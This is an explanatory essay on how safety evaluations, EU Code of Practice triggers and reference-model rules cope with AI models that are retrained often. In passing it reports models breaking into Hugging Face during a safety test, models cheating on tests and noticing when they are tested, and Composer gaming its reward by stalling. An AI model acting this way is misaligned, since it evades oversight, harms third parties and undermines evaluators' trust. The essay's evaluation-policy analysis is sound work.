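# Evaluating AI models that are retrained often and retired quickly

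## Why testing built for major releases struggles with short-lived models

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model writes code, answers questions or does whatever else its developer wants. A safety evaluation tests whether the model could do serious harm. Developers run these tests themselves, and the largest developers also invite outside groups to run them before a big launch. Most of the methods date from when a company released a few models a year and could study each one for weeks.

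Many models now in use don't follow the pattern of major releases. Some developers retrain a product several times a day, others run many specialised variants at once, and some replace a model before a long test of it could finish. Any distinct set of weights that someone puts into use is a version, whether or not it has a public name. A test result is evidence about one version, which may be retired by the time the result arrives.

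### What a safety evaluation measures

Testers began with capabilities, meaning what a model can do when a competent person tries to get it to. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lists offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight among the capabilities that matter. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act and about the closest thing this work has to an official standard. A half-hearted attempt to measure a capability produces a low score and false reassurance, so companies that sign the Code undertake to try at least as hard as the likely misusers would, with tools, careful prompting and extra training.

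Propensities are what a model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to lie but rarely do it. The Code's examples include making things up, colluding with other AI systems, and resisting changes to the model's goals.

Testers also examine safeguards, which are meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. Testers try to defeat these safeguards as an attacker would, usually with jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals) and fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples).

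For some years, companies justified a release mainly by pointing to what the model couldn't do, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* recounted around the start of 2025. That argument was already weakening. Lab-Bench, a test of biology laboratory skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in lab instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the case for releasing it has to rest on its safeguards and on how it tends to behave.

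This makes frequent retraining more worrying than it used to be. The argument that a model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests holds up much less well under retraining than the argument that it is safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. A few more hours of training on programmers' habits will hardly make a threat of a model that is hopeless at virology, but refusals are a product of training, and more training can weaken or remove them.

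### Train, freeze, test, deploy

A developer usually trains a model for weeks or months, occasionally saving a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. At the end, the developer picks one checkpoint and freezes it, so that its weights stop changing. Safety staff, and sometimes outsiders, test the frozen copy, and someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the model goes on sale. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, a company that specialises in such tests.

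Under the Code, the formal version of this is a full assessment. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one (partly through model evaluations), and judges whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. At a minimum, it must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time, for most risks and methods, for evaluators to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. This applies only to full assessments, not to lighter automated checks along the way.

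All of this depends on the model staying frozen. A tester who sees something odd on day three needs the same weights to reproduce it on day ten. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication needs stable access to one model even after updates have superseded it. They also point out that the developer may keep changing the model during a testing window as long as 20 days, leaving the version evaluated too different from the one released. Even a major release can therefore be only partly frozen during testing.

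### Four kinds of short-lived model

Product models retrained on user feedback are the extreme case. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on programmers' responses to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can deploy new weights "as often as every five hours".

A provider can update a model without announcing it, changing the weights but keeping the name. Customers' own tests and any published evaluations then describe a model that no longer handles requests under that name. Even if such updates are rare, they make evaluation difficult because nobody outside the company knows when an old result has stopped applying.

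The problem with niche fine-tunes is more their number than how quickly they appear. Each is a parent model trained further for a particular trade or task, which gives it its own weights. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do the same on a much smaller budget, and may never run a safety test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists fine-tuning for a specific domain among the changes that could raise risk enough to justify retesting.

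Testing before public release can entirely miss checkpoints that are used only inside a company, and these are often the strongest models in existence. Brinton estimates in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal snapshots led its public models by about five points on average on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. His estimate is based on a chart by the evaluation group METR. Internal models have already caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

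### Twenty business days against five hours

An assessment that takes 20 business days spans 28 calendar days, or 672 hours. A developer releasing a version every five hours could ship about 134 versions in that time, and the results would arrive about 667 hours after the assessed version had left service. Assessing every version this way would require about 134 assessments running at once, because the number in progress equals the release rate (one-fifth of a version per hour) times the length of each assessment (672 hours).

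This figure is an upper bound, because five hours is Cursor's fastest pace and the Code does not require a full assessment of each small update. The 20 days also include work that evaluators do only once. Suppose, for illustration, that designing and debugging tests takes three-quarters of the time, so a repeat needs only five business days. That is still a calendar week, long enough for another 33 versions. Reusing the tests would make evaluation four times faster, but it would have to be 134 times faster to keep up with Cursor's fastest pace.

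Major releases are also coming quickly, though estimates of the pace differ. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of the year and September 22, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. The count is the outlet's own, and "flagship" is a loose category. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the software market, found no upward trend in the major labs' releases in a sample starting in November 2025, drawn from the catalogue of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. He put the median gap between large capability steps, of three points or more on the firm's index, at about 3.5 months.

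| What changes | Interval | Number in one 28-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's weights, at the fastest pace (Jackson and colleagues) | 5 hours | 134 |
| Flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI together (新智元) | 19 days | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's models, second half of 2026 (新智元) | 26 days | 1.1 |
| Large steps in the best available capability (Tunguz) | about 3.5 months | 0.3 |

If Tunguz is right, there is more than enough time to fully assess each big jump in capability. Anthropic's 26-day interval is slightly shorter than the window, so assessments there would overlap. This approach does not work for models released between the jumps.

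Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for AI models, based on data from Vercel, which sells hosting tools to developers. If a model's traffic halves every 42 days, a 28-day evaluation that starts on launch day will finish after the model has lost 37% of its traffic. Vercel's customers may well switch faster than most.

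### What the testers report

Evaluators rarely get 20 days. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less can try known prompts and public benchmarks and will catch the obvious vulnerabilities. But they usually can't invent a new test, build custom software around the model to bring out its abilities, or re-run what failed. Finding no problems in a short evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

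By July 2026, some testers had told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single access point with other testing groups, and its usage cap cut off large runs. Compute bills were rising as tests grew, and good test material was also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that one unpublished software flaw for a hard hacking benchmark could cost $50,000 to $100,000. These testers have a stake in better access, and the article has no systematic figures on testing windows, but their complaints are consistent with what Charnock and colleagues concluded from the companies' own documents.

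Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed most of the problem to companies letting evaluators in voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being tested, so evaluators spend part of the shrinking window working out whether the behaviour they see is genuine.

Meanwhile, the tests themselves need more time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that a fixed, tight budget can systematically underestimate what newer models can do. At an access point that passes 100,000 tokens a minute, an evaluation of 200 million tokens would take 33 hours. If five teams running such evaluations shared the access point equally, each would wait nearly a week. At Composer's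 fastest release pace, each version would be replaced before the evaluation finished.

Since the summer, however, Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, though questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, following models through training, testing and internal use.

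Another idea is to make developers wait before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, examine a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a pause of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, half the Code's figure in calendar time. A waiting rule must define what has to wait, which is difficult when models are short-lived. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers starting the clock at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company ends up using, which would require defining what counts as similar.

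### Two opposite errors

Giving every version a full assessment would be a mistake. A single evaluation that uses 200 million tokens would use about 27 billion every four weeks if repeated for 134 versions, and a full assessment contains many evaluations. Expert time is even scarcer, if one company's pilot occupies six specialists for four months. A developer bound by such a rule would in practice stop updating its models, which would also harm safety, because updates deliver fixes as well as faults. annawang allows for this with an emergency exception that would let an auditor clear a patched model early.

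The opposite error is to treat every version as tested because its parent was. The parent's results will usually still apply well enough, but the risk of a bad version accumulates over many releases. Suppose one version in a thousand is materially worse than the last on something that matters, and that versions are independent. The chance of at least one bad version among 134 is then 1 − 0.999<sup>134</sup>, or about 13%. At one in a hundred, it is 74%. Nobody knows the real rate, but it isn't zero. Cursor's engineers found Composer learning to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written.

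A model that can break into other companies' computers can do serious harm even if it is replaced after five hours. A developer can reasonably worry less about a short-lived version if its fault is only a mild nuisance, but replacing the version may not remove the fault. When each version is trained from the weights of the one before, a fault that nobody has noticed will probably still be there in the next.

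## Deciding which changes call for a new evaluation

A developer that can't fully assess every version has to decide which changes put the last assessment out of date. It can set triggers, which are stated conditions that make a new evaluation due, such as a certain amount of further training or a certain number of months. Regulators and AI companies have written several of these since 2023. Most work better for occasional large changes than for a long series of small ones.

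### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Large training runs, even before they finish | Small fine-tunes with large effects |
| Elapsed time | Slow changes that nobody measured | Sudden changes between two dates |
| Change in test scores | Any change in what the tests measure, whatever the cause | Anything the tests don't cover, or that the model hides |
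| New tools, or more computation per answer | New abilities in a model whose weights are the same | Changes to the weights |
| Wider access | A larger number of possible misusers | Changes to the model itself |
| New uses | Hazards that the first assessment never considered | Uses that the developer doesn't know about |
| Incidents and near misses | Faults that slipped past the tests | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

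Regulators like compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, in time to book the testers. But compute only measures how much training took place, and testers want to know what effect it had. Test scores are a closer measure of that, but someone has to run the tests before a score can trigger a new evaluation. A light test suite, meaning a cheap, automated set of tests, therefore has to run either on its own schedule or on every version.

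Some important changes don't alter a model's weights. A model that gains a web browser, or is allowed to reason ten times as long about each question, may manage tasks that it failed in its last evaluation. A rule that calls for a new evaluation only when there is a new version would miss these changes.

A rule that calls for a new evaluation after a set time, such as six months, has to measure that time across a model's lineage, the recorded chain of parents from which a version descends. If a new version appears every five hours, about 876 versions go by in six months, and none of them is ever six months old. The time should be counted from the most recent full assessment in the lineage. Since each trigger misses some cases, a sensible policy combines several and tests when the first one is met.

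### The Code's two levels of testing

Under Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. They can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, breadth of access, inference compute (the computation a model does while answering) or affordances (such as the tools it can use). Measure 1.1 requires each company to describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework, which it shares with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the light evaluations, monitoring after release or serious incidents give cause for concern, the company must test more widely or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

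The Code sets no minimum frequency for the light tests. A company that retrains a product several times a day could test every version or one version a month, if it could defend the choice.

Measure 7.6 covers when to repeat the full assessment. Before release, a company writes a Model Report for the AI Office, arguing that the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must list the foreseeable conditions in which that argument would no longer hold. If a company argued that its model could do little harm without internet access, it would have to list internet access as one of those conditions. These conditions are probably the most useful triggers in the Code, because the people who wrote the safety argument know what it depends on.

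The company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the argument "has been materially undermined". It must do so if one of the listed conditions comes true, or if the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for example through further post-training (the stages that follow a model's first, general training run). Material changes in how the model is used also count, as do serious incidents, including those that involve a similar model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face arguably gave other companies with comparable models a reason to reassess them. Better test methods can also give grounds for an update, even if the model hasn't changed.

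A company that discovers a problem gets "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. If the company is planning a change that would undermine the report's argument, it must finish the full assessment before customers get the new version. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. But if the remaining work took 20 business days, the example given in the Code, the company would have to delay the change by four weeks.

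Much therefore depends on the word "materially", which the Code does not quantify. A company on a five-hour cycle has to keep every update below that threshold or give up the cycle. The company also judges for itself whether an update crosses the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that it doesn't.

Companies don't have to give the AI Office a separate assessment of every version. In the Code's glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, copies of them that have few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A niche version with few customers could easily fall outside that definition.

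The official text is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which also lists the signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Cursor or Moonshot.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

The AI Act imposes duties model by model, so regulators have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the original developer and outsiders differently.

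For the original developer, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first run over a huge body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is "never a new model", according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. A company could retrain one base for two years and sell the results under five names, and the Commission would still count them as a single model. The launch of a new model, the clearest trigger for an evaluation, might therefore happen only once, but the developer would still have to assess serious risks throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

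Anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with the legal duties that brings, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced class, that is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

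Cursor is an outsider in this sense, since it builds Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service is a less clear case. The Commission decides case by case who modified the model, and control of the weights may be decisive.

### Small fine-tunes can have large effects

One-third of the original training compute is a very high threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so an outsider who keeps the model the same size would have to train it on about a third as much data as the original developer did to reach the threshold. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. A specialist firm that fine-tunes once through 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each uses 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

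Even a small fine-tune can matter. Lawyers writing for *Technology's Legal Edge* describe institutions that quickly changed what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets, though this is an observation from legal practice and not an experiment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, also warns that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic doubted that a model could pass its misuse tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

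The European Commission's rules for counting compute also have a gap for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. A developer counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the parent model. Even so, a small model could gain much of a large model's skill with a fraction of the large model's compute.

The European Commission's one-third rule is a poor guide to when a modified model needs testing. The rule settles who takes on legal duties, and the Commission wants most fine-tuning to bring no new obligations. A low threshold would burden many small firms that tune a chatbot for their own trade. But part of the Commission's reasoning is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. The rule therefore relies on the developer to foresee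 the effects of smaller modifications, and no developer can foresee what everyone who downloads its weights will train the model to do.

### Anthropic's former fourfold rule

Anthropic used to set numerical thresholds for when a model needed new testing. Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had comprehensively assessed. A model met that standard if it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model, such as better prompting, had accumulated. If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, though a designated officer could still order it.

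Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as an amount of training compute. If a model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the gain came from better algorithms. This makes it a better trigger for a new evaluation than raw compute, because a small, efficient change can improve a model as much as a large, wasteful one. But it was hard to apply. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and planned to track it during pre-training. The company had no precise metric for fine-tuning, so it used elapsed time as the trigger instead. For a product that changes mainly through fine-tuning, elapsed time would therefore have triggered most new evaluations.

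Anthropic had already lengthened the interval between tests once, from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Under the three-month schedule, it had finished one round three days late, as it acknowledges in its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

A gap between assessments is safe only if the last one found the model far enough below a dangerous level of capability. A model well below that level may be able to improve fourfold without reaching it, but one just under it can't. Anthropic's policy let the designated officer set a limit smaller than fourfold for models close to that level. However, the company conceded in 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how close a model was.

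Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the fourfold rule. Under the July 2026 edition, the company reports on its models' risks at intervals and publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Outsiders no longer have a number to check that judgement against.

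### California's "substantially modified" test

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also relies on the developer's judgement. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the National Law Review. As Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

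The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no threshold for "substantially modified". Instead, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Outsiders can at least read the criteria and object to them. The consequence of a substantial modification is also milder than in Europe, because the developer must publish a report but can do so on the day of release.

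### Forty updates of 1%

Suppose a company updates a model forty times, using 1% of the original's training compute each time. Each update uses far less than a third of that compute, but the running total passes a third at the 34th update and reaches 40% at the last.

The Commission's one-third rule never applies if the company is the original developer. If the company is an outsider, the answer depends on whether its forty updates count as one modification or forty. The guidelines don't make this clear, since they refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. Adding the updates together seems closer to the rule's purpose, because forty small rounds of training add up to as much training as the whole 40% at once. But an outsider that treated each update as a new modification of the previous version would never reach the threshold. If four firms in a chain each made ten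 updates and passed the result on, none of them would reach it either.

Even the running total is approximate, because the guidelines accept estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. Depending on where in that range the original model's true compute lies, the total would pass a third of it between the 24th update and the 44th.

The Commission does add up compute across updates when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. It presumes that a model does once its total training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and developers below that level must track the total throughout the model's life. A model that began at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cross the threshold at the 26th of its 1% updates. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, so a company that had planned all forty updates in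 advance would have to notify the Commission almost immediately.

| Rule | Do small updates add up? | Result after forty updates of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One-third rule, original developer | Rule doesn't apply | Still the same model |
| One-third rule, outside modifier | Unclear | Crossed at the 34th, or never |
| Presumption of systemic risk | Yes | Crossed at the 26th, if the model began at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
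| Code, Measure 1.2 | Depends on the company's chosen trigger | Four light tests, if one is due for every 10% added |
| Code, Measure 7.6 | Probably | Full assessment due if the safety argument no longer holds |
| Anthropic's former rule | Yes | 1.4 times the raw compute, well short of fourfold |
| SB 53, "substantially modified" | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria |

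Under Measure 7.6, changes probably count cumulatively, because the updated model is compared with the safety argument in the Model Report, which stays the same until the company rewrites it. After forty updates, the model must still be consistent with an argument made before the first. A company that only asks whether each update is material on its own could miss a material change that builds up over all forty.

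Anthropic's former rule was the most clearly worded because it measured change from the last comprehensively assessed model. Its weakness was that the step it required was too large. A fourfold increase in raw compute would take 300 updates of this size, although the six-month limit might well come first.

Small changes in test scores accumulate in the same way. If each of forty updates lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by a quarter of a percentage point, the rate falls by ten points in total, yet every update passes a check that allows a one-point drop from the previous version. To prevent this, a developer can compare each version with a fixed, fully assessed reference model as well as with its immediate predecessor. A later version should replace the reference only after a full assessment of its own. Otherwise, a developer might keep passing light tests and never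 be due a full assessment.

### Models that learn while in use

Some systems may not have separate versions to count. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. A chatbot's memory, by contrast, is a set of stored notes that the system looks up without changing its weights. A developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful habit from the weights.

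The imaginary assistant passes its tests and goes on sale. Over the next six months, it may change even if nobody attacks it. It may learn about software attacks from legitimate security researchers, which would put its capability results out of date. It may learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. Or it may become more cautious with the formal, systematic questions typical of a test than with ordinary users' questions.

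In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale. Cursor comes close with Composer, which it trains on users' responses. But Composer learns in batches, and each batch produces a version that someone can test.

A developer could still copy the weights of a continuously learning model at any moment and test the copy with learning switched off. That would help with one of the Initiative's worries about constant testing, that the model may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already commits companies not to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. But the model in service will have changed by the time the copy's results arrive, and if each customer's copy learns separately, there are as many models to test as customers.

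The developer therefore needs to know how far the model has moved since the test. The Initiative proposes a drift bound, a measurable distance from the evaluated state beyond which a new evaluation is due. Distance between the weights is easy to calculate but probably the wrong measure, since a small change in them can weaken refusals. Differences in behaviour on a fixed set of tests are more informative, but only about what the tests cover. The Initiative also suggests detailed logs of what the model has learned, and hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, could show whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. It acknowledges that none of these methods is mature. Learning should also pause when the model crosses a drift bound, because otherwise the model will keep changing while the evaluators work.

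Measure 7.6 is hard to apply to models that keep learning after release. A company must complete a full assessment before it releases a deliberate change, but nobody decides on each individual update. If the updates don't count as deliberate, the company only has to respond within a reasonable time of noticing that its safety argument has failed. A stricter and more sensible reading would treat switching the learning on as the deliberate change. The company would then have to assess in advance how the model behaves on its first day and how far it could drift after that.

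## Reusing a parent model's test results

When a new version of a model doesn't call for a full assessment, the case for releasing it rests largely on tests of an earlier model. For example, a company might spend four weeks establishing that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and then train it a little further on customer-service transcripts. That training is unlikely to teach the model virology, so repeating the tests would almost certainly give the same answer. The company therefore applies the parent model's result to the new version.

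### Six premises

Inheritance is a sound argument if all of these are true:

1. The parent's assessment was right, and nothing learned since has undermined it.
2. The derived model is no better than its parent at anything that matters for the risk in question.
3. Its safeguards are at least as hard to defeat.
4. It is no more inclined to behave badly.
5. People will use it for much the same things, with the same tools.
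6. The tests that compared the two models would have revealed a difference large enough to matter.

How much each premise matters depends on why the parent was acceptable. If the parent lacked the skill to do damage, the safety case rests mainly on the premise about capability, and weaker refusals hardly matter. If the parent had the skill but refused to use it, a derived model can be less capable and still more dangerous. Suppose the parent could give expert help with a pathogen but refused 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, while the derived model is somewhat worse at biology but refuses only half. The derived model would give slightly worse help, but 500 times as often.

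Capability is the easiest thing to compare, because an automated benchmark can measure it with little effort. To compare safeguards, testers have to attack both models with equal skill. Tendencies are harder still to compare, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers will therefore tend to have their best evidence on how the models' capabilities compare, even though safeguards and tendencies matter more once a model has dangerous skills.

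### What qualifies as a reference model

Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns this argument into a rule. It defines a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer model" and applies both terms to each risk separately. For example, the developer of a model tuned on biology papers might reuse the parent model's results on hacking but need to run new tests on biological weapons.

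A reference model must have completed the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out on July 10, 2025, can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process.

The company also needs enough insight into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code presumes that a company has this insight into its own models. It presumes the same for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need to do a full assessment itself, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

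These conditions suit a large developer that builds on its own work. They are much harder to meet for a firm that fine-tunes an open model, because downloaded weights may come with little information about the training data or earlier tests. If the open model came out after July 2025 and the AI Office never received a report on it, it can't be a reference. A signatory that built on it would probably have to do the missing assessment itself.

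### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

To show that another model is similarly safe, a company first identifies that model's risks afresh. The company must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which a risk could lead to harm. A coding model that gains control of laboratory equipment could fail this condition even if all its test scores stayed the same.

The model must also score "lower than or equal to" the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. The official text doesn't specify which benchmarks are relevant. A copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page refers to tests of both general and risk-specific capabilities, and using both is a sensible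 way to apply the rule.

The word "all" makes the requirement strict. If two models are equally capable, the new one will still score higher on about half the tests by chance. On ten independent benchmarks, it would have roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of not scoring higher on any. The allowance for error is therefore essential, but a company could also use it to dismiss a real improvement as chance.

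The company must also not know of any difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. This is the weakest part of the rule, because the company has to measure capabilities but can meet the condition for safeguards and propensities without checking them. Retraining is most likely to damage these two properties. A careful developer would run a light test of refusals and behaviour on both models, and treat the lack of such a test as a reason not to reuse the parent's results.

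The Code requires companies to allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but gives no figure. Measure 4.1, its general rule on safety margins, lists what a margin should account for, including tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people find ways around, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer could apply that last item to inherited results by checking, at each full assessment, how many of those inherited since the previous full assessment were correct.

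The margin should make it harder to pass. Two models that both score 60% on separate samples of 400 questions could plausibly differ by about seven points in either direction, so equal scores don't establish equal ability. A company that wants to rule out a three-point increase needs more questions or a proper equivalence test.

Appendix 2 covers comparisons between one model and another, but the Code will often count a product's successive updates as a single model. For those updates, a company relies on Measure 1.2, which more generally permits it to reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". Measure 1.2 has no criteria for what is appropriate, so the conditions in Appendix 2 are the obvious ones to borrow.

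### What the company can then skip

The main benefit is that a similarly safe model doesn't need the independent external evaluations that Appendix 3.5 normally requires. After release, the company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators the free access that Measure 3.5 would otherwise require. It can omit the public summary of its Model Report. The Code also requires a company to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, but not for a model that is similarly safe for every risk identified.

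The company still has to write a Model Report that justifies its choice of reference model and explains how the new model meets each condition. But the company makes the comparison itself, and a successful comparison removes the requirement for outsiders to examine the new model. A mistaken claim of similarity could easily go unnoticed unless the AI Office studied the justification closely.

In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, illustrated the rule's purpose with a hypothetical company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku and releases them together. These are the large, medium and small models in Anthropic's Claude family. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the most capable model, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it will have very little left to do specifically for Sonnet and Haiku. The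 Code also allows a single Model Report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

The example works because the models are released together and Opus is the strongest. A medium-sized model trained six months later might outscore the old Opus, and then there would be no stronger model's results to reuse. "Similar" safeguards also may not be equally effective. The same refusal training could hold up worse in a small model, and testers would have to attack that model to find out.

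METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that companies can adapt. It allows a company with a similarly safe model to run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds", reduce external evaluation and monitoring for the risks concerned, and simplify its reporting. The company must still fully assess any risk for which the model isn't similarly safe, watch for unexpected behaviour, and revise its decision if new information emerges. The template goes a little further than the Code, whose explicit exemptions don't include lighter internal evaluations. METR doesn't present it as an ideal framework.

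The template also has the company run light evaluations after each post-training phase and at every doubling of effective compute. If each of Cursor's five-hour updates counts as a phase, the company would have to check every version, which it could do with an automated comparison.

### The six-month allowance

A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its safeguards don't work. A company that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped.

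Many versions will have been retired by then, including the hundreds that a product on Cursor's schedule would go through. Even a model that stays on sale would keep only about 5% of its traffic if that traffic halved every six weeks, as in Cawley's data. A company could avoid the missing work by waiting for the affected version to be retired.

The Code has other safeguards against this. Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it, and the six-month allowance doesn't override that. New models also can't claim similarity to a reference model that has already lost that status. But it is more common for the evidence to be merely doubtful, and then six months is far too long for a product that changes every day.

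### Can a derived model become a reference?

The Code has no explicit rule on whether a model that inherited its results can serve as the reference for another. One could argue that it can, because the exemptions are part of the full assessment process. Every model has to go through that process before release, and a reference must have completed it. A model that used the exemptions has arguably completed everything that applied to it.

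The six-month rule, however, supports the stricter reading. It requires a company to finish "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that the inheriting model never completed them. Under the Code, companies should also interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks, and this favours the same reading. METR's template repeats the requirement for a full assessment but doesn't settle the question.

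Developers should follow the stricter reading without waiting for the AI Office to settle the question. It is better engineering, because errors that are tolerable in one comparison build up when each model's results are used as evidence about the next.

### How errors build up in a chain

If a release gate compares each version only with the previous one and allows a one-point drop, thirty versions in a row can pass while the refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 98% to 68%. The share of those requests that the model answers rises sixteenfold, from 2% to 32%.

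In general, if the tolerance is *d* and each version is compared with the one before it, the total worsening after *n* versions can reach *n* × *d*. If every version is compared with the same reference model, the total can't exceed *d*, apart from measurement error. In the example, the second version would have fallen two points below the reference and failed.

This protection takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has the reference model's scores on file and the comparison is a subtraction. The developer should still rerun the reference model now and then to check that the test itself hasn't changed.

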